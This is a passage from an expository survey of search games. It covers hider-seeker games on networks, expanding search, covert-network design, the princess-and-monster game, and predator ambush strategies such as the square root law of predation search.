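| The one with the detour, if y is less than x | 3 + 2y − x |
| The one the searcher walks back to O | 1 + 2y + x |

The search time, averaged over the arcs and over y, is (4 + ln 2)/3, or about 1.564, for every x strictly between 0 and ln 2. No other hiding place is better for the hider. The hider's best plan is to choose an arc at random and a distance x from A with probability density 2e⁻ˣ between 0 and ln 2, which favours points closer to A. The hider's average distance from A is then 1 − ln 2, so even the simple search without detours takes (4 + ln 2)/3 on average.

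A vehicle looking for roadside bombs may be unable to turn round in the middle of a road. Alpern studied searchers with this restriction in *Hide-and-Seek Games on a Network, Using Combinatorial Search Paths* (2017) and solved the game for three arcs of any lengths. When all three have length 1, being unable to turn round partway along an arc raises the value to 5/3, because the hider can then pick a random arc and hide just short of A. The paper also gives a counterexample to Gal's conjecture that an optimal searcher never needs to walk any arc more than twice. In the counterexample, two three-arc networks are connected to the root by short arcs, and an optimal search has to use one of the short arcs at least three times, whether or not the searcher can turn round partway along an arc.

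### How hard the general problem is

In 2015, networks with an odd number of equal arcs were still the only solved networks that were not weakly Eulerian. Lidbetter (2015), in *On the Approximation Ratio of the Random Chinese Postman Tour for Network Search*, therefore asked how much a searcher loses by using the random tour anyway, and showed that it never takes more than 4/3 of the optimal time.

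The proof reuses the gluing argument, which gives a lower bound of μ₁ + μ₂/2 on every network, weakly Eulerian or not. The upper bound uses a theorem in graph theory that every network without bridges has a postman tour no longer than 4/3 of its total length. Half the length of the whole network's shortest postman tour is therefore at most μ₁ + 2μ₂/3, and dividing this by the lower bound gives at most 4/3. On the three-arc network the actual ratio is 2/1.564, about 1.28.

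This guarantee is useful because the tour is easy to find and to follow. A computer can find one in time that grows with the cube of the number of nodes. The searcher then needs only one coin toss, whereas Pavlović's searcher has to choose among infinitely many routes. Computer security researchers have since tested the random tour in simulations.

Finding exactly optimal strategies is probably much harder. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems that have resisted every attempt. *Complexity of Searching an Immobile Hider in a Graph* (von Stengel and Werchner, 1997) proves that a somewhat different game is NP-hard, one in which the hider must use a node and the searcher chooses its own starting node and a path of limited length. The paper is often cited for the broader claim that optimal network search is NP-hard, but its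 result only suggests that Gal's game is hard too and does not prove it.

Researchers have also studied a searcher who knows the probability of the hider being at each node and wants the fastest route on average. *Exact and approximation algorithms for the expanding search problem* (2019) notes that this problem is NP-hard even on trees, although Gal solved the game on trees with a simple formula. The game is easier for the searcher because an optimal hider balances the branches so that any search which finishes one branch before starting another is as good as possible. If the hiding probabilities are not balanced in this way, the searcher may gain by leaving a branch half done, and then has a vast number of routes to compare.

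### When going back costs nothing

Miners can move equipment through existing tunnels far faster than they can dig new ones. A large search party may likewise be able to start on a new path from any place it has reached, without anyone walking back. Alpern and Lidbetter introduced expanding search, a model for such cases, in *Mining Coal or Finding Terrorists* (2013). The searcher chooses a sequence of arcs, each starting from a place already explored, and only searching new arcs takes time.

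If the searcher doesn't have to walk back, a network with two branches from the root is exactly the box game with the branch lengths as search costs. The hider's probabilities are the same as when the searcher must walk back, but the searcher again favours the longer branch. For lengths 3 and 5, it starts with the longer branch with probability 5/8, and the value is 6.125 instead of 8.

On any tree the equal branch density distribution is still optimal for the hider. The value is (μ + D)/2, where D is the average distance from the root to the hider under that distribution. At each fork, the searcher chooses which branch to finish first, favoring the one where the hider is deeper on average. *Constant Factor Approximate Solutions for Expanding Search on General Networks* (Alpern and Lidbetter, 2016) gives the probability of choosing a branch as 1/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2m, where d₁ is the average depth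 in that branch, d₂ is the average depth in the other, and m is their combined length. In the earlier tree with dead ends R, L₁ and L₂, the average depths at the root are 4 and 8/3, so the searcher begins with R with probability 7/12. At the other fork it begins with the longer arc with probability 2/3. This search takes 17/3 on average, or about 5.67, wherever the hider is.

A more general result covers both kinds of search by allowing travel out along an arc to take a different time from travel back, as on a hillside. According to Lidbetter, the value on a tree is (τ + Δ)/2, where τ is the time to tour the whole tree and Δ is how much longer, on average, the journey from the root to the hider takes than the journey back. The hider now balances its probabilities by touring time instead of length. In ordinary search, τ = 2μ and Δ = 0, so the value is μ. In expanding search the return takes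 no time, so τ = μ and Δ = D, and the value is (μ + D)/2.

The same method helps with a predator that has to carry its catch home, a case Alpern called find-and-fetch. With branches of 3 and 5 and the same speed in both directions, the predator takes 12.25 on average to find the prey and return home, exactly twice the value for expanding search. It should again start with the longer branch with probability 5/8. Starting with either branch with equal probability would be a mistake, because prey at the far end of the longer branch also takes longer to bring back.

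Free returns also make the three-arc network easy. The searcher can explore two arcs from O to A and the third from A to O. It can also reverse this search, which still starts at O and begins each arc at a place already reached. Choosing between the two by coin toss gives an average of 3/2, the lowest possible. *Mining Coal or Finding Terrorists* gives the value as μ/2 for every network without bridges, the only networks with a reversible search of this kind.

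When a network has both loops and bridges, the position of the root, where the search starts, can affect the average search time. On the circle with a spike, a searcher who has to walk back needs 2 units of time on average wherever it starts on the circle. In expanding search, the average is also 2 if the root is opposite the spike, but it falls towards 5/3 as the root moves to the foot of the spike.

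For expanding search on general networks, Alpern and Lidbetter found a strategy that takes at most (1 + √2)/2 (about 1.207) times the optimal time. The searcher tosses a coin to choose between two searches that go through each loop in opposite directions and take the branches in opposite orders. When the hiding probabilities are known, there is a fast method for finding the optimal search on trees, but the problem is NP-hard on general networks. *The expanding search ratio of a graph* (2016) considers a searcher who wants to keep the search time small relative to the hider's distance from the root, so that a nearby hider is found quickly. Computing the best ratio is NP-hard for a searcher who does not randomise, and the paper leaves open how hard the randomised version is.

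### When the hider builds the network

A burrowing animal or a secret organisation can choose the shape of its network as well as where to hide in it. If only the capture time matters and the searcher has to walk back, Gal's results already show that, for a fixed total length, the hider should build a tree, which has a value of μ, and avoid loops that the searcher can walk round without covering the same ground twice.

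Hiding the map from the searcher does not help the hider. In a game that Edward Anderson proposed in 1981, the searcher has to find a node in a network it has never seen. Gal and Anderson later found a randomised method of exploring any such network that takes, on average, at most μ, the time needed to travel the network's total length once. A hider at the far end of a single arc of length μ already takes that long to find, so a more elaborate network would not help.

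A hiding place usually has to be useful as well as safe, which makes the best network design less obvious. *A Game of Hide and Seek in Networks* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2019) studies a covert organisation of n members whose leader decides which of them are in contact. The authorities see the network but don't know which member is the leader. They inspect one member, and catch the leader if the leader is that member or one of that member's direct contacts. If they miss, they remove the inspected member, and the leader's payoff depends on how many members remain connected to the leader. If they catch the leader, the leader incurs a penalty.

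In the best network, some or all members may have no contacts, and any others always form either a ring or a core-periphery network. In a core-periphery network, half the members make up a well-connected core and each of the others has a single contact in it (with a small adjustment for odd numbers). If all n members are in a ring, the authorities catch the leader with probability 3/n, and if they miss, the other n − 1 members stay connected. If all n are in a core-periphery network, the leader hides at random among the outer members and the authorities inspect a random core member. They succeed with probability only 2/n, but a miss also cuts off one outer member, so n − 2 stay connected.

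With ten members and no penalty for being caught, if the leader's payoff equals the number of people still connected, the ring gives an average of 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 and the core-periphery network gives 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. If the payoff is the square of that number, the ring is better, averaging 56.7 against 51.2. A higher penalty favours the core-periphery network. If the penalty is high enough, it is best to have no contacts at all, because the authorities then succeed only one time in ten.

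In *Strategic hiding and exploration in networks* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2025), the seeker doesn't see the network in advance. It enters at a known node and discovers the neighbours of each node it visits, much as an intruder moves through a company's computers. Returning to a visited node is free, as in expanding search. The hider wants its treasure to be hard to find but also close to the entrance, where the hider can reach it easily. The game is no longer zero-sum, because only the hider cares about access.

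If the hider has only enough links to build a tree, one equilibrium design is a line from the entrance to a hub, with all the remaining nodes attached to the hub. The seeker explores at random but finishes each branch before trying another. Suppose there are ten nodes besides the entrance. If the hider attaches all ten directly to the entrance and puts the treasure in a random one, the seeker needs 5.5 steps on average. If three nodes form a line and the treasure is in one of the other seven, attached to the end of it, the seeker needs 3 steps to get through the line and an average of 4 more to find the treasure. Each extra step between the entrance and the treasure adds only half a step to the average search, so the hider has to decide how much inconvenience a longer search is worth.

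One extra link lets the hider add a loop, which makes the seeker's branch-by-branch method less effective. Bloch and colleagues found a modified method that adapts when the seeker discovers the loop, but the number of steps it guarantees is slightly higher than on a tree. They suggest that loops could serve as decoys. In an expanding search, a searcher with a map can exploit loops by planning a route that works equally well in reverse, but an intruder who discovers the network one node at a time cannot.

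## Searching for a hider who moves

An immobile hider becomes less safe as the search goes on, because each failed look gives the searcher evidence about where the hider isn't. Moving makes that evidence worthless. In the simplest example, Norris's version of the box game, the hider may change boxes after every unsuccessful look. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* gives the value of this game as the sum of cᵢ/qᵢ over all boxes, where cᵢ is the cost of a look into box i and qᵢ is its chance of success. For two boxes with costs 1 and 3 and looks that never miss, the value is 4, compared with 13/4 if the hider has to stay put. If looks succeed only half the time, the values are 8 and 29/4. Moving then helps the hider proportionally less, because a failed look rules out less when looks can miss.

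### The princess and the monster

The best-known game with a moving hider is the one Rufus Isaacs posed in 1965. A monster searches for a princess in a totally dark room of any shape, and both know where the walls are. The monster moves at a known speed, and the princess may move however she likes. The monster catches her when she is within a capture radius r, which is small compared with the room, and the payoff is the time to capture. Isaacs doubted that the details of the players' random movements would matter much, guessing that "probably any haphazard meandering will do about as well as any other" (quoted in Geupel, 2011, *The 'Princess and Monster' Game on an Interval*).

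Gal solved the game in the late 1970s for convex rooms, where a straight line between any two points stays inside the room. His solution is approximate and becomes exact as r shrinks to zero.

The value follows from how fast the searcher covers ground. At speed 1, a searcher with radius r sweeps a strip 2r wide, so it covers area at a rate of 2r. It needs about A/2r to cover a room of area A, and it finds an immobile hider at a random point after half that time on average, or A/4r. If the hider instead moves so that its position stays uniformly random however much ground the searcher has covered, the searcher's chance of finding it in a short time dt is always 2r dt/A. At this constant rate, the search takes A/2r on average, so moving doubles the hider's time. This agrees with the result of Gal, and of Fitzgerald in the same year, which Hohzaki gives as a limit: 2r times the value approaches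 A as r approaches zero.

In a square room with sides of 100 metres, a searcher with a detection radius of 1 metre and a speed of 1 metre per second takes about 2,500 seconds on average to find an immobile hider and about 5,000 to find a moving one. After 5,000 seconds the searcher is sure to have found the immobile hider, but the moving one still has a 1/e (about 37%) chance of being free.

Gal's hider achieves this by going to a random point, staying there for a while, then going to another random point, and so on. The stay must be neither too long nor too short. Suppose each stay lasts m and the searcher, at worst, knows when each one begins. During a stay the searcher can sweep an area of 2rm without repeating itself, so it succeeds with probability p = 2rm/A, on average halfway through. If T is the expected capture time and the walks take no time, then

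T = p × m/2 + (1 − p)(m + T), which gives T = A/2r − m/2.

Long stays therefore help the searcher, and a hider who stays for A/2r does no better than an immobile one. Short stays mean more walks, and on each walk the hider may run into the searcher. Moving faster doesn't remove this danger, because the hider still has to cross the same ground. In the square room, stays of ten minutes lower T by only 300 seconds, to 4,700. The average walk is about 52 metres long and carries a risk of roughly 1%, compared with 12% for each stay. As r shrinks, the room takes longer to search but the walks don't get longer, so the hider can choose stays that are long compared with a walk and short compared with a full search.

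The searcher divides the room into many narrow rectangles, picks one at random, searches it, and then picks another independently. A fixed route through the whole room would let the hider slip back into ground the searcher had already covered. With random choices, the rectangle the searcher has just left is as likely to come up next as any other. If a rectangle has area a, searching it takes time a/2r and succeeds with probability a/A, so the searcher needs about A/a attempts and a total time of A/2r. In the square room, a strip 5 metres wide takes 250 seconds to search and contains the hider one time in 20, which again gives about 5,000 seconds. This estimate leaves out the walks between rectangles and any movement by the hider during a sweep, both of which Gal's proof has to account for.

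In 1988 Lalley and Robbins gave a method for generating search paths that approach the optimum whatever the radius is, so the searcher doesn't need to know how close it has to get. Alpern, Casas and colleagues (2010), in *A Search Game Model of Ambush vs Active Search Predation*, describe the searcher's movements in this work as "local oscillations".

### Circles, with and without jumping

On a network, the searcher has to reach the exact point where the hider is. A minimax theorem that Alpern and Gal published in 1988 guarantees that this game has a value, although the hider may have no exactly optimal strategy. The hider often does best by leaving a spot just before the searcher arrives, but there is no optimal moment to leave, because leaving a little later would always be slightly better.

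Although the value is known to exist, the circle is the only network with a full solution, which Mikhail Zelikin and Steve Alpern found independently in the early 1970s. The circle has length 1, and both players can move at speeds up to 1. The searcher starts at a random point, tosses a coin to choose a direction, and runs halfway round. It then tosses the coin again and repeats the process until it meets the hider. This strategy is called "co-ha-to", short for coin half-tour.

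We can find this strategy's expected capture time by picturing both results of one coin toss at once, as two searchers who leave the same point in opposite directions and meet on the far side at time 1/2. The hider is between them and cannot get out without meeting one of them, so each half-tour succeeds with probability 1/2. If the hider runs towards one searcher, it meets that one sooner but would meet the other later. These effects cancel, and over all starting points a successful half-tour takes 1/4 on average. The searcher fails once on average before it succeeds, and each failure takes 1/2, so the expected capture time is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 whatever the hider does. The hider can use the same strategy, and by the same argument it survives for 3/4 on average against any searcher. The value of the game is therefore 3/4, compared with 1/2 for an immobile hider.

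The game has proved hard to solve on slightly more complicated networks. For a figure eight with two loops of length 1/2, Hohzaki reports an upper bound of 15/16, due to Alpern and Miroslav Asic. Optimal play there also requires the searcher to stand still at times. A star, in which several arcs meet at a single centre, is a tree, so the game on it has a simple solution when the hider is immobile. *On search games that include ambush* (Alpern, Fokkink and colleagues, 2013) still described the version with a moving hider as unsolved.

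The coin-tossing argument depends on the hider being unable to get past the searcher. Babichenko, Peres and colleagues (2012), in *Hunter, Cauchy Rabbit, and Optimal Kakeya Sets*, study a circle of n points without this restriction. At each step a hunter stays put or moves to a neighbouring point, while a rabbit can jump to any point, and neither sees the other. If the rabbit jumped to a random point every time, it would meet the hunter with probability 1/n at each step and last about n steps. But it can last longer, for a time that grows like n log n, by making mostly short jumps and a few very long ones.

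This works because it bunches the meetings together. Suppose the hunter and rabbit keep moving after they meet. If the rabbit's position at each step is uniformly random, they will share a point once on average in n steps, whatever the hunter does. A rabbit that makes mostly short jumps is probably still nearby after a meeting, so on the order of log n further meetings tend to follow. Since the average over all runs is still one, most runs of n steps contain no meetings, and the chance of at least one is only of order 1/log n.

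The hunter can limit the rabbit's survival time to order n log n, but not by haphazard meandering, so Isaacs's guess was wrong for this game. If the hunter starts at a random point in a random direction and turns round about once per lap, the rabbit can last for a time of order n√n by repeatedly walking √n steps to the right and then jumping 2√n to the left. To do better, the hunter has to randomise its speed. It picks a starting point and an average speed between 0 and 1 at random, keeps to that speed for n steps, and then moves to a new random starting point and picks a new speed.

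### Why the interval is not trivial

The game can also be played on a straight line, usually the interval from −1 to 1. Both players choose where to start, and the searcher's speed is at most 1. The obvious search is to pick an end by coin toss and sweep to the other end. The two possible sweeps cross in the middle at time 1, so one of them reaches the hider by then and the other by time 2, which makes the average capture time at most 3/2. A hider who waits in the middle until just before time 1, then runs to a random end, lasts 3/2 on average against this search. An immobile hider would last only 1 on average against the same search.

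Researchers assumed that this was the whole solution and did not study the game further, according to *The "Princess and Monster" game on an interval* (Alpern, Fokkink and colleagues, 2008). However, the hider's plan works only against a searcher who always sweeps. A searcher who starts in the middle immediately catches a hider waiting there.

Geupel works through a simple mixture that exploits this. The searcher usually sweeps, but one time in eight it starts in the middle. It then runs half a unit in a random direction, turns round, runs to the far end, and finally comes back across the whole interval. The table gives the latest time at which each search can catch a hider who keeps to the right half of the interval. (The hider can always do as well without crossing the middle.)

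| Search | Probability | Hider between 0 and 1/2 at time 1/2 | Hider beyond 1/2 at time 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep from the right end | 7/16 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Sweep from the left end | 7/16 | 2 | 2 |
| From the middle, right first | 1/16 | 1/2 | 4 |
| From the middle, left first | 1/16 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 47/32 | 47/32 |

So the searcher can guarantee 47/32, or about 1.47. This is only 2% better than sweeping, but it shows that sweeping is not optimal.

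To play optimally, the searcher should always move at full speed and, once it reaches one end, run straight to the other. A hider who reaches an end should stay there. The hider gains nothing from being faster than the searcher. If a fast hider followed the same route at the searcher's speed, a searcher behind it still could not catch up, and a searcher ahead would meet it no sooner.

The 2008 paper proves that the value is between 15/11 and 13/9, or about 1.364 and 1.444. The upper bound comes from a strategy in which the searcher sweeps with probability 7/9. Otherwise it starts at a random point and runs in a random direction until it would meet a sweep coming the other way. It then turns, runs alongside that imaginary sweep to the end, and runs back across the interval.

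For the lower bound, the hider stays at a random end with probability 3/11. Otherwise it picks a random point and waits until a sweep from the nearer end would be about to arrive. It runs to the middle just ahead of that imaginary sweep, then turns back to the end. A sweeping searcher takes 1 on average to find a hider who stays at an end and 3/2 to find one who follows the second plan:

3/11 × 1 + 8/11 × 3/2 = 15/11.

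The searcher might start just inside an end, so that it reaches the waiting hider a moment before the hider plans to leave. It then needs only 3/4 on average against the second plan, but it takes so long to get back to the ends that a hider there lasts 3. The overall average is again 15/11, and no other search does better against this hider.

Computer calculations suggest that the true value is closer to the lower bound. In *Numerical Approaches to the 'Princess and Monster' Game on the Interval* (2006), Alpern, Fokkink and colleagues limited the hider to these two kinds of plan but let it choose its starting points with any probabilities. This limit can only lower the value, so the result is a lower estimate for the full game. They put it at about 1.373 and suspected that it was exactly 11/8, or 1.375. Geupel later used a much finer grid and got 1.3727, which makes 11/8 unlikely. In this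 solution the hider stays at one of the ends about a quarter of the time and starts right beside the middle about another quarter. The searcher sweeps about four times out of five.

Alpern and colleagues conjectured that these plans are optimal in the full game too, but could not prove it. If they are right, the best search is about 8.5% faster than sweeping, but the proven improvement is just under 4%. Hohzaki's survey lists the interval game as solved but gives only the two bounds, and the exact value remains unknown. Geupel doubted that anyone would ever find a formula for it, because the optimal mixtures seem so complicated.

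### More than one searcher

A second searcher can make a large difference, because two searchers can close off an area that one cannot. On the circle of length 1, two searchers who start together and run in opposite directions will catch the hider by time 1/2. If they start at a random point, they need 1/4 on average, a third of the time a single searcher needs. Hohzaki traces the more general question of how many searchers are needed to guarantee capture on a given network to a 1976 paper by Parsons.

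Most games about the average capture time have had one searcher. Alpern and Zeng (2022), in *Social Distancing, Gathering, Search Games*, solve a small game with two searchers and one hider on three nodes, each joined to the other two. All three players start at random nodes. In each period, a player stays put with a fixed probability and otherwise moves to one of the other two nodes at random. The two searchers use the same probability of staying put, and the game ends when either is at the hider's node.

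The hider should stay put with probability 0.51 and the searchers with probability 0.28. The average capture time is then only 0.84 periods, because a searcher starts at the hider's node five times out of nine. When the hider survives the start, it lasts about 1.9 periods. If the searchers play optimally, the capture time is almost the same whether the hider always moves or never does.

These numbers apply only to players who move in this random, memoryless way. For example, the searchers cannot agree to keep to different nodes, as real partners would probably want to.

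Alpern and Zeng imagine the searchers as two parents hunting to feed a hungry infant, so neither cares which of them makes the catch. They also solve a version in which each searcher wants to be the one to find the hider, and the two share the prize if they arrive together. The searchers still stay put with probability 0.28, but the hider now does so with probability 1/3, so it moves more often when the searchers compete. (The paper's comment on this comparison has it backwards.) If the hider still stayed put with probability 0.51, either searcher could raise its chance of catching the hider in the next period from 34% to 38% by moving in every period. When the hider stays put with probability 1/3, a searcher has the same chance whether it moves or stays, so neither has a reason to change.

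## When the searcher can wait in ambush

On a few networks, such as the figure eight, a searcher looking for a moving hider does best to stand still some of the time. Steve Alpern, Robbert Fokkink, Marco Timmer and Jérôme Casas built a game around this idea in 2011 to model predators.

Biologists distinguish two ways of hunting. A cruising predator moves about searching new ground, while an ambush predator waits for prey to move. In 1971 the ecologist Thomas Schoener sorted species into one type or the other, and later work places them on a scale between the two. Biologists usually attribute an animal's switch between modes to a change in conditions, such as the weather, the number of prey or the predator's hunger. Alpern and colleagues offer an explanation that works even if conditions stay the same: a predator gains more from each mode by using both. The threat of ambush discourages prey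 from moving, which makes a systematic search more effective, and the threat of a systematic search encourages prey to move, which makes ambush more effective.

### The rules

The search region has area 1 and can be any shape. A cruising searcher covers new ground at a rate of 1, so it could search the whole region in one unit of time. The hider can jump instantly to a random point at any moment. If the searcher is cruising at that moment, the hider escapes and the search starts over. If the searcher is waiting in ambush, it catches the hider. The payoff is the capture time.

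These rules simplify the game on a star network with many arcs, which Alpern and colleagues give as their motivation. A searcher waiting at the centre of the star catches any hider who tries to change arcs, but a searcher exploring an arc misses the move. Removing the geometry makes the game much easier to solve.

The searcher notices every escape and always starts again, although a real predator may give up.

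Neither cruising nor waiting in ambush works well alone. If the searcher always cruises, the hider can jump constantly at no risk and last 1 unit of time on average, twice as long as a hider who stays put. If the searcher always waits, the hider never moves and the search never ends.

### An equation for the capture time

Let s(t) be the fraction of the region the searcher has covered by time t after the hider's last jump. Its slope, s′(t), is the probability that the searcher is cruising at time t. If the slope is 1, the searcher only cruises; if it is 0, the searcher only waits; and if it is in between, the searcher alternates rapidly between the two.

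The hider decides how long to stay in each place before jumping. If it stays for a time m, the expected capture time T satisfies

T = ∫₀ᵐ t s′(t) dt + (1 − s(m)) × [m + s′(m) T].

The integral covers the cases where the searcher finds the hider before it jumps. The hider is at a random point, so the searcher finds it between t and t + dt with probability s′(t) dt, and the capture time is then t.

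The factor 1 − s(m) is the probability that the hider is still free at time m, when it jumps. The searcher is waiting with probability 1 − s′(m) and catches the hider at once. Otherwise, with probability s′(m), the searcher is cruising, so the hider escapes to a new place and can expect to last another T.

### A constant mixture

Suppose first that the searcher spends a constant share a of its time cruising, so that s(t) = at. The equation then gives

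T = (2m − am²) / (2 − 2a + 2a²m).

The hider chooses the m that makes this as large as possible:

| Share of time cruising | Hider's best stay | Average capture time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | as short as possible | 1 |
| 87% | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 1.46 | 1.07 |
| 33% | 2.49 | 1.54 |

Against a hider who chooses its stay in this way, the average capture time is (1 − √(1 − a²))/a³. The average is smallest when a = √3/2, or about 87%. By waiting in ambush 13% of the time, the searcher cuts it from 1 to 0.77.

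A searcher that mixes searching and ambushing in constant proportions still wastes some of its ambushes. Immediately after a jump, the searcher has covered no ground, so all hiding places are equally good and the hider gains nothing by jumping again. Once the searcher has covered most of the region, the hider is probably in the small part that remains. A jump would then force the searcher to start over, so the searcher most needs to guard against jumps at this stage.

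### The optimal plan

The best plan is to cover the fraction

s(t) = t − t²/4

by time t, for t between 0 and 2. The probability of cruising is the slope, 1 − t/2, so the searcher begins by only cruising and gradually shifts to ambush:

| Time since last jump | Fraction searched | Probability of cruising |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

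This plan gives an average capture time of 2/3 whatever the hider does. Take a hider who jumps after each unit of time. The integral in the equation is then 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. The hider is still free at time 1 with probability 1/4, and it escapes with probability 1/2 when it jumps, so

T = 1/3 + 1/4 × (1 + T/2),

which gives T = 2/3.

To check every other m at once, let u = 1 − m/2. Then m = 2(1 − u), the probability of cruising at the moment of the jump is u, and the unsearched fraction is 1 − s(m) = u². The right-hand side of the equation has three parts:

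- The integral is m²/2 − m³/6, which equals 2/3 − 2u² + 4u³/3.
- The time that a hider who is still free has already lasted contributes u² × 2(1 − u) = 2u² − 2u³.
- The fresh start after an escape contributes u² × u × T = u³T.

The terms in u² cancel, which leaves

T = 2/3 − 2u³/3 + u³T, or (1 − u³) T = (2/3)(1 − u³).

So T = 2/3 for every stay longer than zero. A hider who never moves also lasts 2/3, compared with 1/2 if the searcher only cruised. By sometimes waiting in ambush, the searcher takes longer to find a hider who stays put but less time to catch one who moves.

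### The square root law

With this substitution, the probability of cruising is u when the unsearched fraction of the region is u². The searcher should therefore cruise with probability equal to the square root of the unsearched fraction. Alpern and colleagues call this the square root law of predation search.

The searcher should cruise about 71% of the time when half the region is left to search, 50% when a quarter is left, and 10% when 1% is left. If the hider jumps and gets away, the whole region counts as unsearched again and the searcher returns to pure cruising. Over a long hunt with several escapes, the frequency of ambush rises and falls repeatedly.

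The law shows what the searcher can guarantee, but 2/3 is the value of the game only if the hider can guarantee as much. It can do so if the searcher is noisy, meaning that the hider always knows how much of the region the searcher has covered. When a fraction x is still unsearched, the hider should jump during a short time dt with probability

3 dt / (2√x).

This rate starts at 1.5 jumps per unit of time, doubles to 3 by the time the searcher has covered three quarters of the region, and keeps rising without limit.

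At this jump rate, cruising and ambush are equally good for the searcher. Against the square root law, a hider who jumps now escapes with probability √x and then lasts another 2/3 on average, so its expected remaining time is (2/3)√x. If the searcher waits in ambush until the hider moves, it waits one divided by the jump rate on average, which is also (2/3)√x. A cruising searcher may find the hider sooner but may also let it jump to safety, and these two effects cancel.

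In *On search games that include ambush* (2013), Alpern, Fokkink, Gal and Timmer present a version of the game that depends more on chance. The searcher waits in ambush for a period at a time, and the payoff is again the capture time. If these periods are very short and the searcher is noisy, the calculation above still applies, and ambush becomes more likely as the unsearched area shrinks.

### When an ambush can fail

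Real ambushes often fail. If a waiting searcher catches a jumping hider only half the time, and the hider otherwise escapes as if the searcher had been cruising, the probability of surviving a jump rises from s′(m) to (1 + s′(m))/2. The equation no longer has such a neat solution, but solving it numerically gives a value of about 0.76, compared with 0.67 when ambushes always succeed and 1 without ambush.

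When ambushes sometimes fail, the searcher should still begin by cruising and wait more often as the search goes on, but it should ambush more than it would if ambushes always succeeded. With half the region left, it should cruise about 64% of the time, compared with 71% when ambushes always succeed. With a quarter left, it should cruise about 39% of the time instead of 50%. An unreliable ambush deters the hider less, so the searcher has to wait more often to discourage it from jumping. For the same reason, the predator in the game with two burrows looks more often in the burrow where looks often fail.

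### Silent searchers

A silent searcher gives the hider no information about its progress. The hider knows how long it has stayed in one place, but can work out how much ground the searcher has covered only if the searcher always follows the same plan, so the searcher may gain by choosing between plans at random. The searcher can do no worse than in the noisy game, because the square root law guarantees an average of 2/3 whatever the hider knows.

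Robert Arculus studied a version with separate hiding places in a chapter of *Search Theory*. The hider is in one of K cells. In each period, the searcher either inspects a cell or waits in ambush, and the hider either stays put or moves to a random cell, which may be the one it just left. A hider who moves is caught if the searcher is waiting in ambush, but always escapes if the searcher is inspecting a cell, even the hider's own. The searcher knows when the hider has escaped, but the hider does not know which cells the searcher has inspected.

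With one cell, the searcher wins if it inspects while the hider stays or waits while the hider moves. Both players should choose between their two actions by tossing a fair coin in every period. The game then ends in each period with probability 1/2, so its value, the expected time to capture, is 2 periods.

With two cells, the value is about 2.618, the square of the golden ratio. Arculus found an optimal plan for the searcher that reverses the order used in the noisy game. The searcher first waits in ambush for a random number of periods, then inspects both cells without a break. About 62% of the time, it skips the ambush and starts inspecting immediately. The hider, while still free, should move with probability 38% in every period.

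In this game, if the hider has stayed put and is still free, the chance that the searcher is waiting in ambush rises and falls before settling at about 44%. It is 38% in the first period, 49% in the second, 40% in the third and 48% in the fourth. Calculations for up to six cells suggest similar cycles, each lasting as many periods as there are cells.

The difference comes from what a hider can infer from its own survival. If the searcher is noisy, the hider knows that the unsearched area is shrinking and that its position is getting worse. If the searcher is silent, a long quiet spell may mean that the searcher has inspected one of the two cells and will inspect the other next, or that it has been waiting all along. Waiting remains the more likely explanation however long the hider survives. The expected number of uninspected cells starts at 2, then alternately falls and rises until it settles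 at about 1.75. The hider's incentive to move therefore does not keep growing, and the searcher has no reason to wait more and more often.

Many small cells resemble the continuous region. Arculus's calculations, with K cells that each take 1/K units of time to inspect, suggest that the value of the continuous silent game is at least 0.627. This is a conjecture based partly on computer solutions for small numbers of cells. If it is correct, the value is between 0.627 and 2/3, and silence reduces the average capture time by at most about 6%.

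### When the searcher runs out of time

The advice to ambush more often as the search goes on can reverse when time is limited, since a predator may have to stop at nightfall or its prey may leave the area for good. *Ambush frequency should decrease over time during optimal predator search for prey* (Fokkink and Alpern, 2015) adds a time limit to the game. The prey can run or hide, and it escapes if it runs while the predator is cruising or if the predator has not caught it when time runs out. Under these rules, the predator should ambush less often as the search goes on.

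*Optimal search and ambush for a hider who can escape the search region* studies the same kind of contest, in which a hider who flees successfully wins and does not have to hide again. The payoff is now the probability of capture, since the searcher gains nothing from catching the hider sooner.

The reversal follows from a short calculation. Suppose the searcher has D units of time and the hider knows this. A hider who plans to flee at time t has to remain undiscovered until then and has to flee while the searcher is cruising, so it succeeds with probability

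(1 − s(t)) × s′(t).

The searcher should keep this product constant, so that no moment is better than another for an escape. As the search continues, the first factor falls because the hider is less likely to survive that long, so the second factor, the probability of cruising, must rise. The searcher can guard less against late escapes because a hider who intends to flee late must first survive most of the search.

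If v is the constant, integrating the product gives (1 − s(t))² = 1 − 2vt. A hider who stays put for the whole search escapes with probability 1 − s(D). The searcher should make this equal to v as well, which gives

v = √(1 + D²) − D.

This is the probability that the hider escapes. If the searcher has just enough time to cover the region once, D = 1 and the hider escapes with probability √2 − 1, or about 41%. The searcher starts by cruising 41% of the time. Halfway through it cruises 54% of the time, and at the end it cruises all the time, because a hider who has lasted that long has no need to run. The searcher covers about 59% of the region before time runs out. If it cruised all the time to cover the whole region, the hider would flee at once and always escape.

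If the searcher has twice as much time, the hider's chance of escape falls to about 24%. The searcher should then wait even more at the beginning, cruising only 24% of the time, because it has more time left to search.

The calculation assumes that the hider knows how much of the region the searcher has covered. A silent searcher might do better by choosing at random among several plans.

### Waiting where the prey must come

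In all these games, a searcher in ambush can catch a moving hider anywhere. A real predator usually has to choose a place to wait. Zoroa, Fernández-Sáez and Zoroa (2011), in *A foraging problem*, study prey that goes to certain places to feed every day and to another place to drink. The predator can wait at the drinking place or search the feeding places, and its chance of catching prey that it meets depends on the place.

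Suppose that the prey visits one feeding place a day, and that the predator can either visit one feeding place or wait at the drinking place that day. The prey can make itself harder to find by choosing its feeding place at random, but it cannot avoid the drinking place. Suppose also that there are two feeding places, and that a predator that visits the same one as the prey catches it with probability 1/2. If the prey chooses between them by tossing a coin, the predator's search succeeds with probability 1/4. The predator should therefore wait at the drinking place if an ambush there succeeds more than a quarter of the time, and search otherwise.

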